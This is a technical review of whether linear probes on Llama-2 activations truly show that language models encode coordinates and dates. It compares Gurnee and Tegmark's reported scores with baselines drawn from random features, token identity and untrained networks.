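# Baselines for claims that language models encode coordinates and dates

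## What was decoded from language models, and how well?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed that a simple regression can estimate a place's location or the year a person died from the numbers inside such a network just after it has processed the name. The estimates were good enough to draw a recognisable map of the world, even though the network had learned from text alone. They offered these results as evidence that language models build an internal model of the world and do not just store many correlations between words.

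Other people have reproduced the estimates, but that inference is disputed. The dispute is over how much of the success is due to the model, because a place's name, or a summary of which words appear near it, may already contain a good deal of information about the place's location.

### From a name to a list of numbers

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while an unfamiliar name is usually split into several. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the names from Gurnee and Tegmark's study through Pythia-2.8B, an open model built for research, and found that 97% took more than one token and the median name took three.

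The model looks up a fixed vector, the input embedding, for each token. That vector then passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three Llama-2 models in the study), and each layer adds something to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It consists of 4,096 unlabeled numbers in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B. Layer 0 is the input embedding.

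Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, sometimes with a short prompt in front, and saved the activation at the name's last token from every layer. The model processes text from left to right, so only at the last token can attention draw on the whole name. At the start of "St. Peter's Basilica", for example, the vector cannot yet contain anything about Peter or a basilica. Earlier work on how models recall facts, which they cite, had also found information about a subject at its last token, supplied by the early and middle layers.

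### Probes and ridge regression

A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from the activations of a much larger language model, which stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on static word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could recover. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a high score shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model depends on it.

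The probe here is ridge regression, an old and plain statistical method. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per name, and put the true answers into $Y$, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one for a date. Ridge regression then looks for the weights $W$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i} \lVert y_i - a_i W \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j,k} W_{jk}^2$$

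Here $a_i$ and $y_i$ are the rows of $A$ and $Y$ for the $i$-th name. The first term penalizes errors on the training names, and the second penalizes large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the second penalty. The exact solution is $\hat{W} = (\lambda I + A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The probe's predictions are $A\hat{W}$, so each one is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. With a single feature $a$, the solution simplifies to $w = \sum ay \,/\, (\sum a^2 + \lambda)$, so a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weight towards zero.

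The penalty is needed because a probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, enough to fit many chance patterns in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate value, they predicted every training item from a fit to all the others, then kept the value with the smallest error. An algebraic shortcut avoids the thousands of refits this would otherwise require. They did not use the test names to fit the probe or choose $\lambda$.

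### What R² measures

The score is R², the share of the variance in the test items' true values that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator adds up the squared misses. The denominator adds up the squared misses of someone who answers with the mean, $\bar{y}$, every time.

Suppose a probe is tested on three cities with latitudes of about 0° (Quito), 30° (Cairo) and 60° (Helsinki). The mean is 30°, and predicting it for every city gives squared errors of 900, 0 and 900, or 1,800 in total. If the probe predicts 12°, 24° and 48°, its squared errors are 144, 36 and 144, or 324 in total, so R² is 1 − 324/1,800 = 0.82. A probe that predicts 30° for all three cities scores 0, and one that gets Cairo right but swaps Quito and Helsinki scores 1 − 7,200/1,800 = −3. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *r2_score*,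 the standard software routine, the best possible score is 1.0, always predicting the mean scores 0.0, and there is no lower limit. For places, the published figure is the average of the R² for latitude and the R² for longitude.

A high R² can accompany large errors in the real results, as it did in the example, where an R² of 0.82 went with errors of 12 degrees, about 1,300 kilometres, for two cities out of three. The score also depends on how spread out the targets are. An error of a tenth of a degree barely affects the score for places across the world but ruins it for places within New York City, where the denominator of R² is tiny. Errors in dates can also be large despite a high R². Barenholtz gives standard deviations of 396 and 482 years for the death years in two parts of the historical dataset, and an R² of 0.8 leaves a root-mean-square error of √0.2 times the standard deviation,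 or about 200 years.

### The datasets and the scores

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets, three of places and three of things with dates. The table gives their sizes and the R² of the linear probe on test items, using activations from 60% of the way through each model's layers.

| Dataset | Entries | Target | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
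| US places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include towns, lakes and buildings whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. This biases the list towards the English-speaking world. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that it includes far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. About a quarter of the names had a state or province attached. The US list adds counties, colleges and zip codes, and the New York list is the city government's register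 of schools, churches, bridges and housing projects.

The historical figures are the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, with fame judged, imperfectly, by how low a person's ID number is in the Wikidata database. The entertainment set covers songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, each with its creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". All of a creator's works are on the same side of the train–test split, because otherwise one King novel would help to date another. The headlines are from the *New York Times* between 2010 and 2020.

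Across all six sets, R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Gurnee and Tegmark connect this with research on factual recall, in which the early and middle layers retrieve what the model has stored about a subject. But some of the early gain may come only from combining the tokens of a multi-token name, which the model has to do before it can retrieve anything about it.

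R² also rises with model size in every row. The version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, covers the Pythia family as well as Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark single out New York, where they put the largest model at nearly twice the R² of the smaller ones, and suggest that large enough models could form detailed spatial models of single cities. In the table, the ratio of 70B to 7B is 1.6. But size helped least on New York when measured by the share of unexplained variance that the bigger model removes, which is 18% there, 25% for the world and 46% for entertainment. Vector length also rises with model size here. The 70B model's activations are twice as long as the 7B model's, and a probe tends to do better with more numbers to work from.

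Gurnee and Tegmark also tested how robust their scores were. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units raised the score for world places with the 70B model only from 0.911 to 0.926, and lowered the score for headlines with the 7B model from 0.564 to 0.467. They read this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, or at least that one can decode them linearly. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference. To their surprise, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Writing the names in capitals also lowered them, but by less.

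They also trained probes with one type of entity left out, to see whether a probe fitted without, say, natural landmarks would still place them. They measured proximity error, the fraction of all predictions that land closer to an item's true position than the item's own prediction does; chance is 0.5. With Llama-2-70B, the error on world places rose modestly, from 0.113 to 0.147, when the type was missing from training. The error on entertainment rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

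Other people who reran the probes got nearly the same scores. Barenholtz got 0.87 for world places and 0.78 for year of death from Llama-2-7B, where the published values round to 0.88 and 0.79. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on how to interpret probe scores, reran the New York City probe on the same model and got 0.218, against the published 0.219. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained probes on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to place landmarks on a three-dimensional globe, and found an average error of 535 miles on held-out places. That average somewhat understates the model's error, because the test left out some 7,000 places whose country the model could not name.

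*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) takes its release dates and US places from Gurnee and Tegmark. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists Gurnee and Tegmark's study among the evidence for the idea that networks store features as directions in activation space.

### What the authors concluded

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote in their 2023 abstract that their results support the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The 2024 version is milder and refers to "the basic ingredients of a world model" (quoted in Barenholtz). In their discussion, they conjecture that these ingredients underlie a fuller causal model that the network uses for inference and prediction, but they say they have not shown this.

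They also caution that a good score on unseen names means the information is linearly decodable, which "does not imply that the model actually uses these representations". The weights $\hat{W}$ belong to the probe, and the network may not compute the same sum anywhere. They investigated this concern further than most users of probes do. They asked whether the model might hold only country membership while the probe learns the geography from its labels, and they intervened on single neurons to look for signs that the model uses the information.

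### The missing comparison

The study lacks a second set of R² values for comparison. Barenholtz points out that the probing began at layer 1, so the results do not show how much a probe could recover from the input embeddings, before the network has processed them. Gurnee and Tegmark also did not run the probe on static word vectors for the same names, or on a network with random weights. The only condition they call a baseline is a prompt of ten random tokens, which tests whether distraction hurts performance and does not measure how well a probe would do on a simpler input.

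In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy compared models that began training with pretrained word embeddings and models that began with random ones. Probe accuracy was much lower for the models that began with random embeddings. This suggests that much of what the probes found came from the pretrained embeddings and owed little to what the models learned on their task, which is a reason to probe the word embeddings as well.

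Gurnee and Tegmark knew of earlier work that extracted geography from word vectors, but set it aside because those studies "only consider a few hundred well known cities and obtain fairly weak correlations". That description is fair, but the correlations may be weak because the regressions had only a few hundred examples to learn from, whatever the vectors contain. The earlier results couldn't show how well the same vectors would do with tens of thousands of places, a question that Gurnee and Tegmark's new dataset could settle.

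Sebastian Ruder, a language-processing researcher, made a similar complaint in a newsletter response, *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*. He thought the finding was cool but not very surprising given what much older models had encoded. He wanted such studies to draw on prior work for their baselines.

A baseline here is the same probe run on the same items, with a simpler input in place of the trained model's activations. The margin is the amount by which the activations beat it. Belinkov illustrates the need for a baseline with an invented probe score of 87.8, asking, "Is that a high/low number?" That review's suggested comparisons include static word embeddings and randomised versions of the model, and even random features contain a good deal of information that a probe can use. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions, cites a stronger form of the argument,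 that a flexible enough probe can recover any property computable from the input. Location is such a property for most of these places, since their names can be looked up in an atlas. A linear probe is much less flexible, which limits the problem without removing it.

An R² of zero is the score of a predictor that doesn't use the name at all. A second baseline is easily overlooked but needed, because names carry clues about location. "San" and "Saint" are more common in some parts of the world than in others, and someone without an atlas would still guess that "Borden Avenue Bridge" is in an English-speaking country.

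If the same ridge regression that scored 0.911 for world places scored 0.10 on those places from a simpler input, nearly all of the 0.911 would have to be explained by what the trained network adds. If the simpler input scored 0.85, the margin would be about 0.06, and a map drawn without the network would look much like the published one.

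## How far do random features and the tokens of a name get?

The simplest baseline replaces the activations with a list of random numbers. The list carries no information about the name, so whatever the probe scores on it comes from the probe alone. This check is useful because Gurnee and Tegmark say that their probes have enough weights for "substantial memorization".

### Noise and shuffled labels

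Suppose each of the roughly 31,700 training places (80% of the 39,585) gets 4,096 independent draws from a normal distribution, one for each number in a Llama-2-7B activation. Ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ set to 0, looks for the weighted sum of these columns that comes closest to the true latitudes. The columns span a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 31,700-dimensional space. On average, a random slice captures a share of any fixed target equal to the ratio of the two dimensions, so with $p$ features and $n$ training places:

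$$R^2_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{p}{n} = \frac{4{,}096}{31{,}700} \approx 0.13$$

The probe has found nothing, yet on its own training names it appears to explain 13% of the variance in latitude.

On new places the accidental weights do harm. The new noise has no connection with the old, so the weights push each prediction away from the mean in a random direction. If the latitudes have variance σ², the expected sum of the squared weights is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$, and that is also the expected extra squared error per place. Dividing by σ² gives the loss in R²:

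$$R^2_{\text{test}} \approx -\frac{p}{n-p-1} = -\frac{4{,}096}{27{,}603} \approx -0.15$$

With the 8,192 features of Llama-2-70B, the same sums give 0.26 on the training places and −0.35 on the test places.

Ridge regression removes most of this damage. For noise of unit variance, a penalty of λ multiplies each least-squares weight by about $n/(n+\lambda)$ and the loss in test R² by about the square of that. If λ is nine times the number of training places, the weights fall to a tenth and test R² rises to about −0.001. Leave-one-out cross-validation will find a penalty of this kind, because each left-out place is excluded from the fit and so reveals the same loss in accuracy as a test place. Barenholtz searched penalties up to 100,000, about three times the number of training places. Even at that limit, the noise probe's test R² would be within 0.01 of zero, and its prediction for every place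 would be very close to the training mean.

Shuffled labels test the same thing by giving the probe the real activations but shuffling the coordinates at random among the training places. The in-sample figure is again $p/n$, since the argument depended only on the number of columns, not their contents. The tuned test score is again about 0.

So the capacity of the probe cannot explain a test R² of 0.88. This is a weak conclusion, though, because the score on unseen names had already established most of it. Memorizing the coordinates of the training names helps with a new name only if it has something in common with them. Names do have a lot in common, and neither noise nor shuffling accounts for that.

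### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a more demanding kind of shuffling. The paper used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The vectors came from ELMo, an early network whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one tag at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout. A probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

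Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, where the tags are random. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe is barely more accurate on real tags but far better at memorizing random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only a tenth of a point.

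The comparison also changed how they interpreted ELMo's layers. A linear probe did slightly better on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was much more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the identity of a word is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the tag. A probe for coordinates could easily use the identity of a place name in the same way.

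A control task of this type needs words that recur. Hewitt and Liang note that its ceiling is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus chance on the rest. If the unit is a whole place name, hardly any test name has appeared in training, so giving each name random coordinates amounts to shuffling the labels again. Any probe would score about 0 on this control and look perfectly selective. A more informative version would give every token a random coordinate and label each name with the average of its tokens' coordinates. A probe that did well on those labels would be reading token identities from the activations, which is the ability of concern here.

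Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks altogether. They point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize memorization when so much of knowing a language consists of it. The objection also applies to geography, where knowing that Iowa lies at about 42° north is a matter of memory too.

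A larger problem is that people conclude too much when a probe passes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity shows only that the real labels are easier to predict than random ones from the same vectors. Real coordinates, unlike random ones, are related to the words in place names, so a plain table of which tokens each name contains would also pass, even though it has no representation of anything.

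A control in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Feuerstein and colleagues built a time axis by subtracting the average vector of a few late texts from that of a few early ones, then ranked all the other texts by their position along it. One dataset covered a newspaper's World section from May 2020 to October 2025, with one averaged vector per day. To check that the axis was not an accident of high-dimensional noise, they also picked seed days at random and assigned them to "early" and "late" without regard to date. Random days in their true order gave much higher rank correlations than random days in arbitrary order, and they conclude that the arrow of time is spread through the whole dataset.

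That control rules out noise, but not vocabulary. News from the spring of 2020 uses many more words about lockdowns than news from 2025, so a word count would pass the same control. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge this and list topical drift, jargon and changes in grammar as possible explanations. In preliminary runs they masked the most obvious clues (years, events and people's names) and the order still emerged, but the rest of the vocabulary remained.

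### Does a longer vector explain the score?

Even if capacity can't produce a high test score from noise, it could still bias a comparison between two informative inputs of different lengths, such as Llama-2-7B's activations and a 300-number word vector, or the activations of a large model and those of a small one.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran ridge probes for the world places on several families of models, from very small ones up to Llama-2, and found that R² rose steadily with model size. To show that this was not just because larger models have longer vectors, they concatenated each representation with itself, which doubled its length without adding knowledge. The scores got slightly worse, and they concluded that dimensionality alone was not responsible.

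The control is weaker than it looks. If $A$ is the matrix of activations, the doubled matrix $[A\;A]$ has the same rank as $A$, so the probe has no new directions to use. Its prediction is $A w_1 + A w_2 = A(w_1 + w_2)$, which depends only on the sum $w = w_1 + w_2$. The cheapest way to reach a given sum is to split it equally, and the penalty then becomes

$$\lambda\left(\left\lVert \tfrac{w}{2} \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert \tfrac{w}{2} \right\rVert^2\right) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

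Ridge regression on the doubled activations with penalty λ is thus equivalent to ridge regression on the originals with penalty λ/2. If λ is tuned finely in both cases, the predictions are identical. The slightly worse scores probably reflect a penalty that was a little too weak. Either way, the experiment couldn't have shown an effect of dimension even if there was one.

Shortening the long vectors is a better test. Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 principal components, to match the length of the static word vectors in that study. These components are the 300 directions along which the training activations vary most, chosen without using the labels.

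| Input | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, all 4,096 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, 300 components | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full length | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B, 300 components | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Removing 93% of Llama-2-7B's dimensions lowers R² by 0.01 or 0.02, so the number of dimensions explains very little of the score. The loss is larger for fine detail. The correlation between predicted and true latitude within a country falls from 0.35 to 0.29, which suggests that some of the local information lies in directions along which the activations vary less. 300 well-chosen summaries of a long vector may hold more information than a network only 300 numbers wide would have learned, but that doesn't matter for deciding whether the probe wins by having more weights.

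Gurnee and Tegmark had run a similar test with a different aim. They cut the activations to far fewer components, as few as a handful, and found that the rank correlation rose much faster than R² as they added components back. They took this as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. They argued that the information must account for a good deal of variance to appear in the first dozen components, and that the probe needs the extra parameters only to convert the model's coordinates into degrees or years. The first point is sound, but a component that explains a lot of variance need not be a coordinate. The first few components separated different types of entity, and a component that separated Spanish-sounding names from Slavic ones would also put places in roughly the right order.

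### Random codes for tokens

Pure noise ignores the name, so a better baseline uses noise that depends on it. Pimentel and colleagues take a similar approach, using "control functions" instead of control tasks. A control function replaces the context-dependent vector for a word with one that depends only on which word it is. One version starts each word with a random code and adjusts the codes while training the probe. They found that in English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. Vectors from the language model BERT reduce it to 0.23 bits, and the codes reduce it to 0.64. Knowing only which word it is therefore removes 82% of the uncertainty, compared with 94% for BERT.

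For a place name, the equivalent is to give each token in the vocabulary a fixed random vector and represent the name by the average of its tokens' vectors. The vectors contain no geography, but a short calculation shows that the averages still carry a good deal of information about the name.

Let token $t$ have a random vector $r_t$ of $d$ independent numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The inner product of such a vector with itself is close to 1. With any other token's vector it is close to 0, with a typical error of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. If name $i$ has $m_i$ tokens and contains token $t$ a total of $c_{it}$ times, its representation is $x_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_t c_{it} r_t$. The inner product of two names is then

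$$x_i \cdot x_j = \frac{1}{m_i m_j}\sum_{s,t} c_{is}\,c_{jt}\,(r_s \cdot r_t) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{m_i m_j}\sum_t c_{it}\,c_{jt}$$

because only the terms where $s$ and $t$ are the same token survive. When no token repeats within a name, the sum on the right is the number of tokens the two names share.

Ridge regression uses its inputs only through these inner products. Its prediction for a new name is $k^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $K$ contains the inner products between training names, $k$ contains those between the new name and the training names, and $y$ contains the training labels with their mean removed. Two sets of features with the same inner products therefore give the same predictions, so regression on averaged random codes is approximately regression on a bag of tokens, that is, a list of the tokens in each name, scaled by the name's length.

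Random codes only approximate the token counts they stand in for, because Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 32,000 vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 4,096 dimensions. The small errors add up over thousands of names, so the random codes would probably do somewhat worse than the token counts.

A toy example shows how such a regression places a name it has never seen. In the quarter of the world places that have a state or province attached, it originally came at the end, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark kept these modifiers, since many of the places were obscure or ambiguous without them, but moved them to the front to make "Iowa's Dallas County". Take three training names in this style, and suppose that each has four tokens (a state, "'s", a name and "County"):

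| Training name | Latitude |
|---|---|
| Iowa's Story County | 42.0° |
| Texas's Dallas County | 32.8° |
| Texas's Travis County | 30.3° |

The new name, "Iowa's Dallas County", shares three tokens with the first name, three with the second and two with the third, so the inner products are 3/16, 3/16 and 2/16. It overlaps as much with Dallas County in Texas as with its neighbour in Iowa. But the regression fits all three latitudes at once. With a very small penalty and an intercept, it starts from a base of 36.0°, adds 3.0° for "Iowa", subtracts 3.0° for "Texas", and subtracts only 0.2° for "Dallas", because "Texas" already accounts for most of Dallas County's southerly position. "'s" and "County" are in every name and get no weight. The prediction is 36.0 + 3.0 − 0.2 = 38.8°, compared with a true latitude of 41.7° and a mean of 35.0° for the training names.

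With only three names, the regression splits the weight for a northern latitude between "Iowa" and "Story". If the training set had many Iowa names, each with a different second word, the regression would put nearly all the weight on "Iowa", and its prediction would be much closer. It would place almost any test name that begins with "Iowa's" somewhere near Iowa.

### Clues to place

Gurnee and Tegmark moved the modifiers so that the probe would not read the activation of a token that names a state or country. This works for the input embedding of the last token, which is "County" in the example, but not from the first layer onwards, because attention can carry information about "Iowa" forward to "County". They kept each creator's works on the same side of the train–test split, and did the same for the buildings of a single New York complex such as LaGuardia airport, but they describe no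 such rule for names from the same state.

The modifiers alone could give a token baseline a substantial R². If the modified names, which make up a quarter of the dataset, lie as far from the world mean as other places do, on average, then a predictor that placed them exactly and answered with the mean for everything else would score an R² of 0.25. A regression on tokens would not place them exactly, but it could come close, because a state is small on the scale of the world.

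Other names indicate their location less directly. English Wikipedia titles often include a word for the type of thing, and types are unevenly spread. British railway stations are overrepresented, for example, so a token regression would shift its prediction for any name containing "railway station" towards Britain. In the US list, the first digit of the zip codes runs from 0 in the north-east to 9 on the Pacific coast. A bag of tokens would capture only part of this pattern, because it records which digits occur but not which comes first.

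The language of a name can also indicate where a place is, and it shows in endings as well as in whole words like "San" and "Saint". Chevallier and Wichmann (2024) wrote a software package for mapping such patterns, and one of their first examples is a map of names ending in "-by" in Great Britain and Ireland. The ending is Scandinavian and is common in the parts of England where Scandinavians settled. In France, names in "-ac" are mostly from the south-west. *Modeling Swiss Toponyms with NLP* reports an impression that "-ikon" is typical of the area around Zürich and "-igen" of places further west, and describes a model trained to predict the likeliest location of any Swiss-looking name, including invented ones.

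People who need to locate obscure places use these regularities. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) describes Bhugol, a method for locating places that are missing from gazetteers, the dictionaries that list place names with their coordinates. One version of Bhugol estimates a place's location from the spelling of its name, without any other information about the place. It collects known places that share a prefix or suffix, finds the tightest geographical clusters among them, and returns the centre of the most representative cluster.

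How much of this a bag of tokens would capture depends on where the tokenizer cuts. If it splits the name of an unfamiliar English village so that "by" is a separate token, the regression can learn a weight for that ending. If it cuts one letter earlier, the ending is spread across several tokens, depending on the letter before it. Sequences of characters are a better input because they include every possible ending.

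Names can also mislead. Godey and colleagues mention Fully, a town in Switzerland, whose name in lower case is a common English word. Gurnee and Tegmark had to remove duplicates from their US list because there are 31 Washington counties. In the Feuerstein study, the Statue of Liberty landed far from New York, possibly because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are ordinary words. A method that uses only tokens cannot resolve such cases, so a model with knowledge of particular places should do better on them. For part of their work on longitude, Feuerstein and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by supplying the country along with the city, as in "Manhattan, United States", which may have contributed to the rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.85 that they report for three stretches of the globe.

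### Clues to date

For historical figures, a rough idea of the period is enough to predict the year of death fairly well. Barenholtz divides the dataset into three eras: before 500, from 500 to 1400, and after 1400. Predicting each person's death year as the average for the era in which they died would give an R² of 0.80, higher than the 0.785 achieved by the probe on Llama-2-7B.

Names often indicate when a person lived. "Blanche of Castile", one of Gurnee and Tegmark's examples, has the form of a medieval noble's name, while "Carl Sagan" has a modern first name and a hereditary surname. A single name like "Cleopatra" is likely to be ancient. Tokens such as "of", "ibn" and "II" should get useful weights, and so should common first names, because they go in and out of fashion. These cues don't distinguish two people of the same generation, but that barely lowers R² when the dates span nearly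 3,000 years.

Splitting the entertainment set by creator removes most of the value of the creator's name as a clue, but first names and the vocabulary of titles can still help. Feuerstein and colleagues dated book titles with and without the author's name and found that including the name improved accuracy.

Headlines reveal the most, because they are whole sentences about current events. One of Gurnee and Tegmark's examples reports that pilgrims, "Fewer and Socially Distanced", had arrived in Mecca for the hajj. In a dataset covering 2010 to 2020, the phrase "socially distanced" is almost enough on its own to identify the year as 2020. The names of presidents and ministers also indicate the date, though a little less precisely.

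### Published scores from text alone

*How High Is 0.6?* compares each probe score with a "floor", the R² that simple inputs allow, and a "ceiling", the R² that the full input allows. For the published probes of language models, the floor comes from the input text alone. The paper then reports the share of the distance from floor to ceiling that the activations cover. For historical figures, this share is 0.46 with Llama-2-7B and 0.58 with Llama-2-70B. For headlines, it is 0.21 and 0.54.

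One can work back from these shares to the floors. If $f$ is the floor and $c$ the ceiling, each share equals $(R^2 - f)/(c - f)$. The two models give two equations for each dataset, and with Gurnee and Tegmark's published R² values they put the ceiling at about 1 in both cases. The floors follow:

| Dataset | Floor from text | Llama-2-7B | Margin | Llama-2-70B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
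| Historical figures | about 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.18 | 0.835 | 0.23 |
| Headlines | about 0.45 | 0.564 | 0.12 | 0.746 | 0.30 |

For both datasets, the text alone gives more than three quarters of Llama-2-7B's R². The largest model does better, especially on headlines, where it beats the text by two and a half times as much as the smallest model does. These baseline scores may be a little higher than strict baselines would be, because the paper's general procedure fits several kinds of regression to the simple inputs, including nonlinear ones, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's main probe is linear.

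For entertainment, by contrast, the activations cover at least 0.75 of the distance. If that holds for Llama-2-7B as well as for the largest model, the floor can be no higher than about 0.15. One would expect a low floor from a split that keeps all of a creator's works on one side. The low floor makes the release dates of songs, films and books the hardest of the three to explain by the wording of the input.

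Nobody seems to have published the comparison that follows from the derivation above, a ridge regression on token counts for the world places with the original split. The closest is Barenholtz's average of trained input embeddings, but that average reflects both which tokens are in the name and what training has stored in each token's vector. The experiment needs only the public dataset and a tokenizer, and it would show how much of the 0.88 comes from names like "Iowa's Dallas County".

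## What does a probe find in an untrained network?

An untrained network has a language model's architecture but random weights. It has learned nothing from text, so it has no knowledge of coordinates or dates. It is a more realistic baseline than averaged random codes because each name goes through the same tokenizer and number of layers as in the trained model, and comes out as a vector of the same length. If a probe scores well on that vector, its accuracy comes from the name and the labels the probe was trained on.

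### What random weights pass on

Random weights scramble their input but don't erase the information in it. A square matrix of independent normal draws has an inverse with probability 1, so a linear probe can in principle undo the multiplication. A transformer loses even less, because its residual stream is a sum that includes the input embedding.

It is less obvious how the rest of a name reaches the last token. In "Iowa's Dallas County", everything but "County" has to come through attention, which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far. In a trained model the weights depend on what the tokens are. In an untrained one with the usual small starting weights, the scores behind them are all close to zero, so every token gets nearly the same weight. Ignoring the MLP and the rescaling of vectors between steps, the last of a name's $m$ tokens has roughly this activation after one layer:

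$$h \approx e_m + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} M e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the input embedding of the $j$-th token and $M$ is a random matrix, the product of two of the layer's weight matrices. If the embeddings are random vectors of length 1, the inner product of two names' activations is about

$$h \cdot h' \approx s + \frac{g^2 c}{m\,m'}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the names end in the same token and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the number of tokens they share, and $g$ is the factor by which $M$ stretches a vector. The second term is the one that makes averaged random codes equivalent to a bag of tokens. The first gives extra weight to the final token, so all counties look somewhat alike, and so do all railway stations. If $g$ is small, the ridge penalty suppresses the rest of the name and the probe has to rely mostly on the last token.

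Deeper layers add traces of word order. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token of a name enters the running average at every position in the name, while the last enters only the final one. In a three-token name, the part of the last token's activation that has been averaged twice gives the three tokens weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. This part also passes through a second random matrix, so it lies in different directions from the part averaged once, and a probe can tell the two apart. The MLPs add random nonlinear functions of these sums, which may preserve some information about which tokens occur together.

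Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how far such information travels. In three randomly initialized networks, they added a random vector to the activations of one sentence in a list of nine, then trained a linear probe on a later, untouched token to identify the sentence. The probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens, while controls without the added vector stayed near the 11% expected by chance. The vector was eight times as long as a typical activation, so an ordinary word would leave a much weaker signal. But a place name is only a few tokens long, so information from its first token has a much shorter distance to travel.

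With random embeddings, the tokens "Iowa" and "Nebraska" are as unrelated as any other pair, so the probe has to learn a location for each from the training examples that contain it. If none of a name's tokens occurred in the probe's training data, the prediction will be close to the mean of the training labels.

### Which weights to randomize

"Untrained" can mean several things. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared four variants of the Pythia models with the trained originals. The variants carry over directly to probes for places and dates:

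| Variant | Input embeddings | Layers | What a probe could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training | which tokens the name has, and some of their order |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | random, likewise | the same |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | trained | random, likewise | the same, plus whatever training stored in each token's vector |
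| Control | fresh noise every time a token occurs | trained | nothing about which tokens the name has |

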